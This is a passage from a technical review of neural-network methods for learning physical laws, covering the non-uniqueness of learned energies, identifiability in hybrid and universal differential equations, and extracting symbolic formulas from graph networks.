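Evidence from outside the recordings can decide which quantity is the physical energy. For example, if friction brought the mass to rest, it would release $E_1$ as heat. *Ambiguity appearing on the Hamiltonian formulation of Quantum Mechanics* (López, Griselda and Martínez-Prieto, 2016) shows that the two descriptions also lead to different quantum systems. The usual system has equally spaced energy levels above a lowest one, while the other's levels go down without limit.

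They also use a recipe that turns a conserved quantity into a Lagrangian. Applied to the square of the energy of a one-dimensional spring with $\ddot x = -x$, it gives

$$L = \tfrac{1}{12}v^4 + \tfrac12 x^2v^2 - \tfrac14 x^4.$$

Here $L_{vv} = x^2 + v^2$ and $L_x - L_{xv}v = -x(x^2 + v^2)$, so the acceleration is again $-x$, except when the mass is at rest at the centre, where this calculation does not determine it. A symbolic search on this function would return three fourth-degree terms, even though the system is an ordinary linear spring.

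These cases have special structure. Offen cites a result that typical systems with two or more position coordinates have no alternative Lagrangians. For those systems, the energy is unique once $L$ and the momentum are fixed at one state and one component of the Euler–Lagrange expression is fixed at a point that is not a motion. Researchers usually test these networks on simple textbook systems, which are the most likely to be exceptions. In all these cases the acceleration formula still gives the right law, so a researcher should compare accelerations between models before comparing Lagrangians.

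### Where the better forecasts come from

Energy-based networks often forecast better than plain neural ODEs. Gruver and colleagues tested whether this is because the networks have learned the true energy. A Hamiltonian network conserves its own learned energy, so they measured how well it conserved the true one. Models with equal forecasting errors violated conservation of the true energy about equally, whether or not they were Hamiltonian, and the violation grew with time for both kinds.

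They then trained a plain neural ODE with a penalty that pushed its vector field toward one that some Hamiltonian could produce, without requiring the network to output that Hamiltonian. Forecasts barely improved, even at the best penalty strength. Most of the advantage in the comparison described earlier came from the second-order constraint, which a split Hamiltonian implicitly contains.

The Hamiltonian network kept an advantage on chains of pendulums described by angles. Gruver and colleagues suggest that the energy is easier for a network to learn in those coordinates because it has far fewer terms than the acceleration. The advantage disappeared for pendulums on springs in ordinary $x$ and $y$ coordinates, where energy and acceleration are about equally complicated. On the MuJoCo robots, which have contacts and motors, the Hamiltonian network did worse than even the plain neural ODE.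 A good forecast from an energy-based model is therefore weak evidence that its scalar is the energy, because models without an energy function can achieve most of the same gain.

*Which priors matter?* (Botev, Jaegle and colleagues, 2021), a NeurIPS benchmark, compared such models on 17 data sets, mostly image sequences. The systems included springs, pendulums, molecules, games and a camera moving around a room. Each model inferred a starting state from five images and trained on the next 60. The test measured how much of a 256- to 1,000-step sequence the model could predict before its images diverged from the true ones.

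A neural ODE trained to run forward and backward in time had the best average rank in both directions. Every continuous-time model solved the plain spring. For two bodies under gravity, the Hamiltonian and Lagrangian models stayed accurate for 29% and 34% of the sequence, and the plain neural ODE for all of it. Botev and colleagues judge the Hamiltonian design better than the Lagrangian one, though not significantly so. Their forward scores hardly support this, since the Lagrangian model was ahead on eight data sets and behind on five. They also found that when energy-based models learned a system well, their long forecasts varied less.

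The benchmark scores images, so it cannot show which model learned the right law. It does show that building in energy conservation does not guarantee a better forecast when the network must also find the coordinates.

### Do two trained networks agree?

Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks each have their equations built in. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) asked which description a network would learn if its design allowed either. They call each trained network an "AI scientist". The networks differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights.

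MASS (Multiple AI Scalar Scientists) uses a separate network for each physical system to turn position $x$ and velocity $y$ into a scalar $S(x, y)$. A fixed layer then computes candidate terms from $S$. It starts with four vectors, $x$, $y$, $S_x$ and $S_y$, and multiplies each by zero, one or two matrices chosen from the second derivatives $S_{xx}$, $S_{yy}$ and $S_{xy}$ and their inverses. With six matrices to choose from, this gives $4 + 24 + 144 = 172$ terms. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts the acceleration as a sum of these terms with learned weights. Penalties on the weights and activations favour sums with few terms.

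The list includes the terms of both textbook theories. Hamilton's equation for momentum uses the single term $-S_x$, and the Lagrangian formula uses $S_{yy}^{-1}S_x - S_{yy}^{-1}S_{xy}\,y$. The list also includes $x$ itself, so a weight of $-1$ on that term solves the simple oscillator without using $S$. Training did not find this solution. In one run on the oscillator, 42 weights made up 99% of the final layer's total size, although most of the corresponding terms were nearly proportional to one another.

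Fu and colleagues trained models with 50 random seeds on each of four systems separately: an oscillator, a pendulum, a body under gravity and a relativistic oscillator. In larger runs with 1,000 seeds, they introduced these four systems one after another, then two invented ones, with 10,000 training steps at each stage. They counted a model as correct if its error stayed below 0.005 on every system introduced so far.

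The outcome depended strongly on the seed. One model failed when the pendulum was added, another at gravity and another at the relativistic oscillator. Some failed on an easier system and recovered when harder ones were added. The share of models that had been correct at every stage fell steadily. The order of the systems also affected which terms the models relied on. Models that began with the oscillator relied on terms containing $x$, while those that began with harder systems put more weight on $S_x$ and $y$. The average number of important terms fell as systems were added, but was still above six at the end.

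Fu and colleagues measured agreement by multiplying each term by its weight for 512 sample states and extracting the single pattern that accounted for most of the variation. These patterns correlated strongly between seeds, apart from some reversals of sign, and the paper concludes that the scientists do agree. But according to its appendix, the pattern for the four basic systems is mainly the true acceleration, so any two models that predict the acceleration well will correlate on it, whatever scalars they contain. The learned scalars looked quite different, with contours ranging from ellipses to hyperbolas to nearly straight lines.

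A second measurement compared each $S$ with the kinetic energy $T$ and potential energy $V$ by fitting $S \approx c_1T + c_2V$. A theory was classed as Hamiltonian, $T + V$, if the two coefficients had the same sign, and as Lagrangian, $T - V$, if they had opposite signs. More than 90% of models were Hamiltonian after training on the oscillator or the pendulum, but Lagrangian theories were more common from gravity onward.

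The first three systems all have $T = y^2/2$, so $S_{yy}$ is 1 in either theory. The acceleration is $-S_x$ if $S = T + V$ and $+S_x$ if $S = T - V$. Since the final layer learns its own weights, the two theories differ only in the sign of one weight. Both fit the data equally well, so the 90% majority reflects how these networks train.

For the later systems, Fu and colleagues tested whether the weighted terms could be regrouped into each textbook formula. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

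| System | Lagrangian | Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic oscillator | 0.9999 | 0.9995 |
| First invented system | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Second invented system | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Double pendulum | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Random pairs of terms usually failed the test, so the high Lagrangian scores are not automatic. The abstract suggests that Lagrangian dynamics remain "the singular accurate family of descriptions" in a rich space of theories.

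The architecture may offer a simpler explanation for the switch. The network took positions and velocities as inputs. In these coordinates, the Lagrangian formula holds exactly, but the true Hamiltonian generally does not satisfy Hamilton's equations. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice rules out the Hamiltonian and that the switch is therefore "not extremely surprising". They propose letting the network learn its own coordinates as a fairer test.

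The Lagrangian is also not the only accurate option on the list. In one dimension, any acceleration $a(x, y)$ equals $-S_x$ if $S$ is minus the integral of $a$ over $x$ at fixed $y$. For example, the relativistic oscillator has $a = -x(1-y^2)^{3/2}$, which $S = \tfrac12x^2(1-y^2)^{3/2}$ reproduces. Because each system has its own $S$, the single term $-S_x$ could fit all six one-dimensional systems at once. This $S$ need not be an energy or even stay constant. Since the data allow this solution, training's failure to settle on it shows a bias in the method. The double pendulum is a better test because it has two positions, and a single scalar cannot produce every acceleration this way.

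Convergence on the Lagrangian form thus shows that the form works in these coordinates and that training can reach it from many starting points. It cannot show that this form describes nature better than Newton's or Hamilton's, which make the same predictions for these systems. Training also could not have found a theory missing from the 172 terms.

### Conserved quantities in ordinary networks

Researchers can also search for an energy in a network that has no physics built in. In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (2026) trained DreamerV3, a network that predicts future video, on images of a swinging pendulum. Bao then searched 1,819 products of the network's internal activations for a weighted sum that stayed nearly constant during each recording but differed between recordings. Because the square of an energy is as constant as the energy itself,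 Bao also favoured sums that could generate the network's own motion roughly as a Hamiltonian does.

In three trained networks, the search result correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. This agreement alone is weak evidence, because a frictionless pendulum has essentially one independent conserved quantity and six untrained networks gave correlations of 0.17 to 0.91. Bao therefore repeated the search on networks trained on a damped pendulum, which has no such quantity, and the correlations fell below 0.1.

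The network did not keep its energy-like quantity constant when it predicted many frames without new images. Forcing the quantity back toward its starting value at each step reduced the error over 50 steps by 2.9% to 3.5% in all three networks. Random constraints of the same kind typically raised the error by about 54%. But in one of the three networks, 7 of the 20 random constraints also reduced the error, the best by 21.9%.

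## Separating the known and unknown parts of a law

An energy function describes a whole system at once, but researchers often know only parts of a law, such as one term in the equation or the fact that friction and stiffness forces add together. Hybrid models use this partial knowledge in differential equations where known physics supplies the structure or some of the terms, and neural networks supply the rest. Each network is labeled with the term it is meant to represent, such as "friction" or "interaction". But the motion depends only on the combined effect of the terms, so a label can be wrong if part of the effect can be shifted from one term to another without changing the total.

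### Friction and stiffness

Suppose an oscillator's acceleration is a function of velocity plus a function of position, $\ddot x = f_1(v) + f_2(x)$. Adding 3 to $f_1$ and subtracting 3 from $f_2$ leaves every acceleration the same. When a mass hangs from a spring, gravity adds a constant to the acceleration, and which function contains that constant can't be determined from the motion. A researcher could require $f_2(0) = 0$, with $x$ measured from the spring's unstretched length, but gravity would then appear in the friction curve as a force on a mass at rest. Requiring $f_1(0) = 0$ instead correctly puts gravity in the position term.

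Gonzalez (2026), in *Integrating prior knowledge in equation discovery*, proves that under certain conditions this constant is the only freedom. The unknown functions are called characteristic curves, by analogy with the current–voltage curves of electronic components, and each has its own network. The oscillator also responds to a driving force $F(t)$, which the experimenter measures, so that $\ddot x = f_1(v) + f_2(x) + F(t)$. The proof compares two trained models that both fit:

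1. Let $\delta_1(v)$ be the difference between their friction curves and $\delta_2(x)$ the difference between their position curves. Both models give the same accelerations, so $\delta_1(v) + \delta_2(x) = 0$ at every visited state.
2. If $x$ and $v$ vary independently, we can hold $x$ still and change $v$. Then $\delta_2$ stays the same, so $\delta_1$ must too.
3. Hence $\delta_1$ is a constant $C$, and $\delta_2 = -C$.

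Putting the true law in place of one model shows that each learned curve is correct up to a constant.

The condition in step 2 is stricter than Gonzalez's explanation of it, which is that $v$ is not a single-valued function of $x$. The frictionless spring released from 1 cm fits that explanation because it passes each position at two velocities. But on its path, $x^2 + v^2/4 = 1$, the differences $\delta_1 = kv^2/4$ and $\delta_2 = k(x^2 - 1)$ add up to zero for every $k$, and neither is constant. A model could therefore fit this recording perfectly and still contain a spurious friction term. The proof does hold if the recordings fill a connected area in the plane of position and velocity.

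Prior knowledge can make up for missing data here. Both spurious terms are even functions, whose output stays the same when the input changes sign. If the researcher requires odd functions, whose output changes sign with the input, the single swing determines both curves over the recorded range. For friction, this requirement assumes that drag is equally strong in both directions.

Gonzalez added a penalty for departures from odd symmetry when fitting a simulated stick-slip system, whose dry friction jumps when the motion reverses. The penalty raised the mismatch with the data slightly, from 0.017 to 0.019, but cut the error in the friction curve from 0.046 to 0.016, so choosing the fit with the lowest mismatch would have given the worse friction curve.

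Another experiment used a chaotic Duffing oscillator with 10% noise added to the driving force. The 100 models trained on a single recording learned almost identical position curves, but all the curves had the same small ripples around the true one, presumably because every model had fitted the same noise. The close agreement between the models therefore did not show how accurate they were.

Some forms of the law leave no free constants. If friction is proportional to velocity but its strength depends on position, then $\ddot x = f_1(x)\,v + f_2(x) + F(t)$. Two models that fit must satisfy $\delta_1(x)\,v + \delta_2(x) = 0$, where $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the differences between their versions of $f_1$ and $f_2$. If the data include two different velocities at the same position, both differences must be zero there, so a single swing is enough. For two coupled oscillators, each with its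 own friction and a force that depends on the distance between them, there are free constants again. The proof also fails if the oscillators move in step, because the recording then contains only one value of the distance.

The assumed structure may be wrong. Gonzalez proposes fitting the model to several data sets and rejecting the structure if the learned curves differ between them. Suppose the true acceleration is $-x - x^2v$ plus the driving force, and the experimenter drives the oscillator so that $x = A\cos t$. Then $x^2 = A^2 - v^2$, so the friction term $-x^2v$ equals $-A^2v + v^3$, a function of velocity alone. The additive model therefore fits each recording perfectly. But the learned friction at $v = 0.5$ is $-0.375$ for $A = 1$ and $-1.875$ for $A = 2$, so the additive structure fails the test.

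Curves can also differ between recordings because neither recording determines them, as with the frictionless swing. Fitting a single pair of curves to all the recordings together distinguishes this case from a wrong additive structure. In this example no pair fits both recordings, so the additive structure is wrong.

### Interactions between units

Neurons, neighbouring animal populations and people in an epidemic all influence one another through a network of connections. A common model for such systems is

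$$\dot x_i = F(x_i) + \sum_j A_{ij}\,G(x_i, x_j),$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if units $i$ and $j$ are connected and 0 otherwise. The function $F$ describes what a unit does by itself, and $G$ describes the effect of one neighbour. If every unit has $k$ neighbours, adding any function $h(x_i)$ to $G$ and subtracting $k\,h(x_i)$ from $F$ changes nothing, because the sum over neighbours grows by exactly the amount that $F$ loses.

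In a ring of objects that exchange heat, each object has two neighbours, and the true law has $F = 0$ and $G = x_j - x_i$. Choosing $h(x_i) = x_i$ gives $F = -2x_i$ and $G = x_j$. This false law predicts the same temperatures on the ring, but it describes objects that cool by themselves and only gain heat from warm neighbours. The predictions differ when the number of neighbours changes. If an object and its three neighbours all have temperature 1, the true law gives no change, but the false one gives $3 - 2 = 1$, so the object would heat up.

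This freedom disappears when units have different numbers of neighbours. If a unit with two neighbours and a unit with three both pass through the state $x$, then $F(x)$ would have to change by both $-2h(x)$ and $-3h(x)$, which is possible only if $h(x) = 0$. The argument applies only at states that both kinds of unit visit, so if the well-connected units are always hot and the others always cold, $h$ remains undetermined. The neighbours' states also need to vary independently, since otherwise the extra term in $G$ could depend on $x_j$ as well.

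In *Stretched and measured neural predictions of complex network dynamics*, Vasiliauskaite and Antulov-Fantulin (2024) trained a model with separate parts for a unit's own term and its neighbours' effects. Their main training network had 100 units, with a 10% chance of a connection between any two, so the number of neighbours varied around 10. They then applied the model to a network with a 60% chance of connection. The average error in the predicted rates of change fell from 0.8% to 0.72% for heat flow and rose from 0.29% to 0.87% for a model of disease spread.

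They ran this test to measure generalisation, but it also checks the split, because a misplaced $h$ would have caused large errors on a network with about six times as many neighbours per unit. The training data were unusually favourable, though, because they were exact rates of change at random, independent states.

### Known terms with unknown coefficients

A universal differential equation (UDE) keeps the known terms of an equation and replaces each unknown function with a neural network or another flexible approximator. Training adjusts the network's weights together with any unknown coefficients in the known terms. Loman and Baker distinguish UDEs from physics-informed neural networks, which usually approximate the solution itself and only penalise departures from the known equations. A UDE's solution obeys its equations to within numerical error.

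An unknown coefficient can trade off against the network. Loman and colleagues give the example of an oscillator with

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = f(x) - kx - cv,$$

where a network represents $f$, and $k$ and $c$ are unknown. Raising $k$ by 1 and adding $x$ to $f$ leaves the acceleration unchanged. For the frictionless spring with $\ddot x = -4x$, training could return $k = 4$ and $f = 0$, but also $k = 6$ and $f = 2x$. A researcher might take the latter for the discovery of a new outward force. No amount of data on the motion can decide between them, although a separate measurement of $k$ would. The drag coefficient $c$ doesn't have this problem, because the network has no access to velocity.

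Loman and colleagues prove a general version. A learned function is not identifiable if its equation also contains a known term with unknown coefficients, the network already receives all of that term's inputs, and neither the function nor those coefficients appear in any other equation. Identifiability also fails if every equation contains both an unrestricted network that receives the full state and a known term with unknown coefficients.

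As described earlier, they also proved that a fully unknown system is identifiable if and only if its full state is observed. When the full state is observed, the data therefore determine the total right-hand side of each equation but not how it divides into known and learned parts, so the hybrid model recovers no more than a plain neural ODE would.

When some variables are unmeasured, Loman and colleagues eliminate them, as in the earlier example of two quantities that stimulate each other. There, measuring only $X_2$ did not determine $f$, because each quantity had its own unknown decay rate. If both decay at the same rate $d$, elimination gives

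$$\ddot X_2 + 2d\,\dot X_2 + d^2X_2 - f(X_2) = 0.$$

The coefficient of $\dot X_2$ determines $d$, and the remaining terms then determine $f$. The table gives this result and others from the same paper.

| Equations | Measured | What ideal data determine |
|---|---|---|
| $\dot X_1 = f(X_2) - dX_1$, $\;\dot X_2 = X_1 - dX_2$ | $X_2$ | $f$ and $d$ |
| $\dot X_1 = f(X_2) - X_1$, $\;\dot X_2 = (X_1 - 1)X_2$ | $X_1$ | $f$, except for the scale of its input |
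| $\dot X_1 = f(X_2) - dX_1$, $\;\dot X_2 = X_1 - f(X_2)$ | $X_2$ | $f$ and $d$, unless $d = 1$ or $f$ is a straight line |
| the same equations, with $f$ locally invertible and not a straight line | $X_1$ | $d$, and $f$ except for a sideways shift |
| $\dot X = f(X) + 1/f(X)$ | $X$ | $f$ or $1/f$, without showing which |

The second row has no unknown coefficients, but $f$ is still ambiguous. A doubled $X_2$ satisfies its equation equally well, so the data don't determine the scale of $X_2$, and $f$ can be stretched to match. In the third row, $f$ appears in both equations, which is usually enough to determine it.

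Knowing where a function must be zero can also restore identifiability. In a predator–prey model, let

$$\dot X_1 = \alpha X_1 + f(X_1, X_2), \qquad \dot X_2 = g(X_1, X_2) + \delta X_2,$$

where $X_1$ is the number of prey and $X_2$ the number of predators. Without further knowledge, $\alpha$ would trade off against $f$, and $\delta$ against $g$. But $f$ and $g$ describe encounters, so they are zero when either species is absent. The prey's growth without predators then determines $\alpha$, and the predators' decline without prey determines $\delta$.

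Loman and colleagues prove that all four unknowns are identifiable if both species are measured. If only the prey are measured, $\alpha$ is still identifiable but the other three are not. These results assume ideal data. If the recordings never come close to a state without predators, a flexible $f$ can compensate for a wrong $\alpha$ at the recorded states and drop to zero outside them.

A separate question, practical identifiability, is whether finite, noisy data determine an unknown closely enough. To test this for a coefficient, Loman and Baker use a profile likelihood. They fix the coefficient at a series of values, retrain the rest of the model, including the network, at each one, and plot the log-likelihood of the best fit. A sharp peak means that the data determine the coefficient, and the values whose log-likelihood is within about 1.92 of the peak form an approximate 95% confidence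 interval. For the oscillator's $k$, the plot would be flat, because $f$ can compensate for any value.

For a learned function, they compare many fits from different starting weights, as described earlier. They keep only fits at least as likely as the true parameters, which is possible only in simulations, where those parameters are known. For real data, they suggest basing the threshold on the best fit found.

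In their simulated reaction networks, replacing a known formula with a neural network often had little effect on how well the data determined the other coefficients. Building in knowledge about a function, such as that it never decreases, could make the function substantially more identifiable. They also found that a learned function can protect against errors a wrong formula would cause elsewhere in the model.

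### Conservative and non-conservative forces

Physicists often want to separate forces that conserve energy from those that don't, because an apparent loss of energy can point to something missing from the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Machine-Learning Non-Conservative Dynamics for New-Physics Detection*, combined a Lagrangian network, which produces a conservative force $f_c$, with an ordinary network for the remainder $f_n$. They note that this split is generally not unique, and choose the one with the smallest non-conservative part. Their loss is

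$$\|f_c + f_n - f\| + \lambda\,\|f_n\|,$$

where $f$ is the true force and the bars denote average size over the data.

Each unit of non-conservative force reduces the error by at most one unit and adds at most $\lambda$ units to the penalty. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the loss is therefore lowest for an exact fit with the smallest possible $f_n$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the loss is lowest when $f_n$ is zero, even if this leaves an error. A jump in the error at $\lambda = 1$ shows that no Lagrangian can produce the whole force. Liu and colleagues used this method to detect friction in a simulated double pendulum, Neptune's pull in the orbit of Uranus, and the effect of gravitational waves on two bodies spiralling together.

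The smallest non-conservative part is not always the physically correct one. If a motor pushes a cart with a constant force, that force goes into the conservative part because it has the same form as uniform gravity. Even drag can count as conservative if the particle moves only forward, because the Lagrangian $L = v\ln v - \gamma x$ gives $\ddot x = -\gamma v$ and $v + \gamma x$ stays constant. Given only a recording of such a particle, the ideal detector would detect no friction.

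The opposite problem occurs with Neptune. Its pull on Uranus is ordinary gravity, which conserves energy if the state includes both planets. It counts as non-conservative here because the model leaves Neptune out, so the force appears to depend on time.

### What a penalty selects

Preferring the smallest non-conservative part is a form of regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss to favour some models over others. Morina and Holler (2026), in *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, prove a general result about what such a penalty can achieve. Their model is a system of partial differential equations,

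$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = F(t, u, \varphi) + f(t, u),$$

where $F$ is the known physics, $\varphi$ its unknown parameters and $f$ the learned term. The penalty on $f$ is

$$\int |f|^\rho + \max|\nabla f|, \qquad \rho > 1,$$

over a bounded region that contains the visited states, and a further penalty applies to the parameters. The theorem states that, with complete and noise-free measurements, exactly one combination of $\varphi$ and $f$ has the lowest total penalty among all those that fit.

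The uniqueness argument is short:

1. Complete measurements determine $u$, so every candidate that fits has the same $u$.
2. Suppose two different candidates tie for the lowest penalty. The theorem requires $F$ to depend on $\varphi$ in a linear way (apart from a constant), so the average of the two candidates also fits.
3. The penalty is strictly convex, which means that the average has a lower penalty than the two candidates. This contradicts the tie.

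Morina and Holler also prove that networks trained on incomplete, noisy data approach this solution as the data improve and the networks grow, provided the weights in the loss change at suitable rates. In one of their examples, the method recovers the missing physics when the penalty includes the slope term, but fails when the penalty contains only the size of $f$.

The theorem guarantees a unique answer, but that answer may not be the true law. The total rate of change is correct at the visited states, and $f$ is also correct there if the data determine the contribution of $F$ or if $F$ has no unknown parameters. The penalty determines $f$ everywhere else.

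For example, suppose the true law is $\dot x = -x$ and two recordings start at $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, so all visited states lie between these values. A network learns the whole right-hand side $f$ on the range from $-3$ to 3, with $\rho = 2$. The data force $f = -x$ between $-1$ and 1, where the slope already has size 1. Beyond $x = 1$, the penalty is lowest when $f$ returns to zero with a slope of the same size, reaches zero at $x = 2$, and stays there. The model then predicts that a quantity starting at 2 never changes, while under the true law it initially falls at a rate of 2.

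The penalty can also determine the split between the known and learned parts. Morina and Holler point out that if $F = \varphi u$, subtracting any number $c$ from $\varphi$ and adding $cu$ to $f$ leaves the dynamics unchanged. The example above then becomes $\dot x = \varphi x + f(x)$. Adding $\varphi^2$ to the penalty puts the minimum at $\varphi \approx -0.79$, with $f \approx -0.21x$ at the visited states. This result is the same whether the known term actually supplies all of the decay or none of it, so the fit recovers the true split only if that split happens to have the lowest penalty.

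### Choosing the size of the network

A researcher can choose a network small enough for the data to determine its weights, instead of penalising a large one. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) presents a version of this approach called iNODE. The network appears as an explicit formula inside the differential equation, and its weights are treated like any other unknown coefficients.

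Their procedure considers only networks with at least four measurements per trainable parameter. After fitting each one, it computes confidence intervals from the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the data constrain the parameters near their fitted values. It then ranks the networks by fit, simplicity and the width of these intervals, and can remove weights that are both small and poorly determined.

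The researchers compared iNODE with conventionally trained models on four simulated systems. In the simulated epidemic, the models had data only on the number of infected people and had to infer a transmission rate that changed over time.

| System | Parameters, iNODE | Parameters, conventional | Error measured in | Error, iNODE | Error, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped oscillator, fully learned | 32 | 1,362 | motion from a new start | about 4% | 12–14% |
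| Damped oscillator, one equation known | 33 | 881 | motion from a new start | below 1.5% | 24–26% |
| Two interacting species | 14 | 630 | learned interaction rates | 2.0–3.8% | 2.3–5.5% |
| Epidemic | 8 | 34 | learned transmission rate | 0.16% | 20.35% |

The epidemic example shows most clearly that a model can forecast accurately even when one of its parameters is wrong. The conventional model predicted the epidemic's course with an error of at most 1.10%, although its transmission rate was off by about 20%.

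The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing a network by identifiability, because the two approaches also trained their models differently. On the oscillators, the conventional models had errors of 4% to 8% even on their training data, which suggests that training did not find a good fit. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto acknowledge that networks of the same size performed very differently under the two approaches, so size alone cannot explain the results.

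Confidence intervals for weights are also an imperfect guide to the function, because different weights can represent the same function. A network with two hidden units, like the one iNODE used for the epidemic, can represent only simple curves, so its narrow intervals are trustworthy only if the true transmission rate is also a simple curve.

The effect of adding a second experiment is easier to interpret, because the network stayed the same. For the oscillator with one known equation, dividing the same number of measurements between two starting points reduced the widest confidence interval from 881% to 278%, and removing weak weights reduced it to 84%. For the epidemic, the widest interval was 1,757% with 60 measurements of one outbreak. Following that outbreak for longer, with 80 measurements, reduced it to 474%, but taking 40 from each of two outbreaks with different starting numbers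 reduced it to 17%.

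## Turning a learned component into a formula

Plots and confidence intervals describe a learned component, but a physicist usually wants an equation to compare with theory. Symbolic regression can supply one by searching for a short formula. The idea is decades old. *An algorithm for discovering Lagrangians automatically from data* (2015) credits an early program, BACON, with rediscovering the ideal gas law, Ohm's law and Coulomb's law from experimental data. A formula extracted from a trained network inherits the network's errors and depends on search choices, such as how much accuracy to give up for a shorter formula.

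### A network built from messages

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, set out a procedure that several later studies follow. They simulated groups of 4 or 8 particles under known forces, including springs, electric charges and attractions proportional to $1/r$ and $1/r^2$. They then trained a graph network, which treats the particles as points joined by links and computes accelerations in three steps:

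1. A message function, which is a small neural network, takes the properties of two particles and outputs a list of numbers, called the message from one to the other.
2. The graph network adds up all the messages that a particle receives.
3. A node function, also a small neural network, takes this sum and the particle's own properties and outputs its acceleration.

This layout resembles Newtonian mechanics, where an object's acceleration is the sum of the forces from all its neighbours divided by its mass. But training compares only the predicted accelerations with the simulation, so a message need not be a force.

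After training, the researchers recorded the main component of the message for 5,000 pairs of particles, together with the masses, the charges, the separations $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, and the distance $r$. A program called Eureqa then searched for formulas that give this component in terms of the other quantities. It keeps a population of formulas, alters and combines them at random, and favours those that are short and accurate. Finally, the researchers replaced the networks with the formulas and refitted the constants to the original data.

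Splitting the problem this way makes the search manageable. If the message function and the node function each have a billion candidate formulas, searching for both at once means considering $10^{18}$ combinations, while searching for each separately means considering only two billion formulas. When the researchers gave Eureqa the raw data on six particles without a network, it found only meaningless formulas that fitted badly.

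### Why the messages have to be short

A message with more components than the force can encode the force in an unrecognisable form. Suppose the particles move along a line, so each force is a single number $f$. The two-number message $(f + w,\ w)$ gives the right acceleration for any function $w$, because the node function can subtract the sum of the second numbers from the sum of the first. If $w$ is large, neither number looks like the force. A one-number message can't disguise the force this way, because the node function has no second sum to subtract.

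Cranmer and colleagues sketch a proof that short messages must match the forces up to a linear map. For one receiving particle, let $e_1, e_2, \dots$ be the messages from its neighbours, $f_1, f_2, \dots$ the forces they exert, and $\phi$ the node function. We ignore the mass for now.

1. If the network is accurate for any number of neighbours, then $\phi(e_1 + e_2 + \dots) = f_1 + f_2 + \dots$
2. With a single neighbour, this becomes $\phi(e_1) = f_1$.
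3. Hence $\phi(e_1 + e_2) = \phi(e_1) + \phi(e_2)$, and a continuous function with this property is linear.
4. If a message has as many components as a force and $\phi$ is invertible, each message is the force multiplied by a matrix.

The matrix can rotate, stretch and mix the components of the force. For springs in two dimensions, whose force is proportional to $r - 1$, the search returned

$$0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y - \frac{0.60\,\Delta x + 1.37\,\Delta y}{r} - 0.0025.$$

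Apart from small errors, this is $(r-1)/r$ times $0.60\,\Delta x + 1.36\,\Delta y$, the spring force measured along one slanted direction. The formula gives the force's dependence on distance but not its strength, because the node function can rescale the message. The small constant at the end can appear because the node function can subtract it when the number of neighbours is fixed, just as a constant could be moved between a unit's own term and its interactions in the earlier example.

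The matrix may also depend on the receiving particle. In the simulations with a force of $m_1m_2/r^2$, the extracted formulas contained the sender's mass $m_2$ but not the receiver's mass $m_1$. The receiver's mass cancels out of its acceleration, and the node function could undo any factor of $m_1$ in the message. Someone who mistook the message for the force would wrongly conclude that the force doesn't depend on the receiver's mass.

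The researchers compared four kinds of message. In the table, the match is the share of the variation in the main message components explained by a linear combination of the true force components. The last column covers charges, springs, $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ forces, each in two and three dimensions.

| Messages | Prediction error, $1/r^2$ in 2D | Match with true force, $1/r^2$ in 2D | Force laws recovered |
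|---|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, no restriction | 1.6 | 0.004 | 0 of 8 |
| as many numbers as dimensions | 1.6 | 0.993 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on their size | 1.2 | 0.990 | 6 of 8 |
| 100 noisy numbers, penalty on the information they carry | 9.3 | 0.770 | 4 of 8 |

The unrestricted network predicted accelerations as well as the one with the shortest messages, but its messages were almost unrelated to the forces. Restricting the messages does not guarantee that they will match the forces either. For charges in three dimensions, the network with a penalty on message size had the lowest prediction error of the four, but its match with the true force was 0.002 and the search for a formula failed.

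### Choosing one formula from a list

Longer formulas can usually fit better, but some of the improvement comes from copying the network's errors. Eureqa therefore returns the best formula it has found at each level of complexity, which counts the operations, constants and variables. Cranmer and colleagues choose the formula with the highest score

$$-\frac{\Delta \ln(\text{error})}{\Delta(\text{complexity})},$$

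where both changes are relative to the next simpler formula on the list. These are seven of their eleven candidates for the $1/r^2$ attraction in two dimensions, with the scores that follow from their errors:

| Formula for the message | Complexity | Mean error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-184\,\Delta y/r^2$ | 8 | 914 | 0.25 |
| $-142\,m_2\Delta y/r^3$ | 12 | 160 | 0.44 |
| $(2.78 - 152\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 14 | 131 | 0.10 |
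| $(31.6\,\Delta x - 152\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 16 | 69 | 0.32 |
| $(3.61 + 20.9\,\Delta x - 154\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 18 | 42 | 0.25 |
| $(6.07 + 19.9\,m_2\Delta x - 154\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 20 | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| $0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3\,m_2\Delta x - 153\,m_2\Delta y)/r^3$ | 22 | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The expected form is $m_2(a\,\Delta x + b\,\Delta y)/r^3$, where the extra power of $r$ cancels the length of the separation. No candidate has exactly this form. The rule narrowly selects the formula of complexity 12, which leaves out $\Delta x$. The formula of complexity 20 is almost nine times as accurate but has a spurious term, $6.07/r^3$. A slightly different way of counting complexity would reverse the choice. Both formulas have the right dependence on distance and mass, so the physical conclusion holds either way. For the $1/r$ attraction, the rule clearly selects a formula of the right form.

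Preferring simpler networks can preserve physical properties that a measure of accuracy misses. Desai and Strachan (2020), in *Parsimonious neural networks learn interpretable physical laws*, trained networks to predict a particle's next position and velocity and penalised every weight that was not zero or another simple number. They supplied the force through a separately trained network, so the networks only had to learn the equations of motion. The best network was a standard numerical scheme for Newton's second law, with an error in the mass of about 3 parts in 10,000. Some of the more complex networks fitted the data better, but they conserved energy less well and did not retrace their path when run backwards in time.

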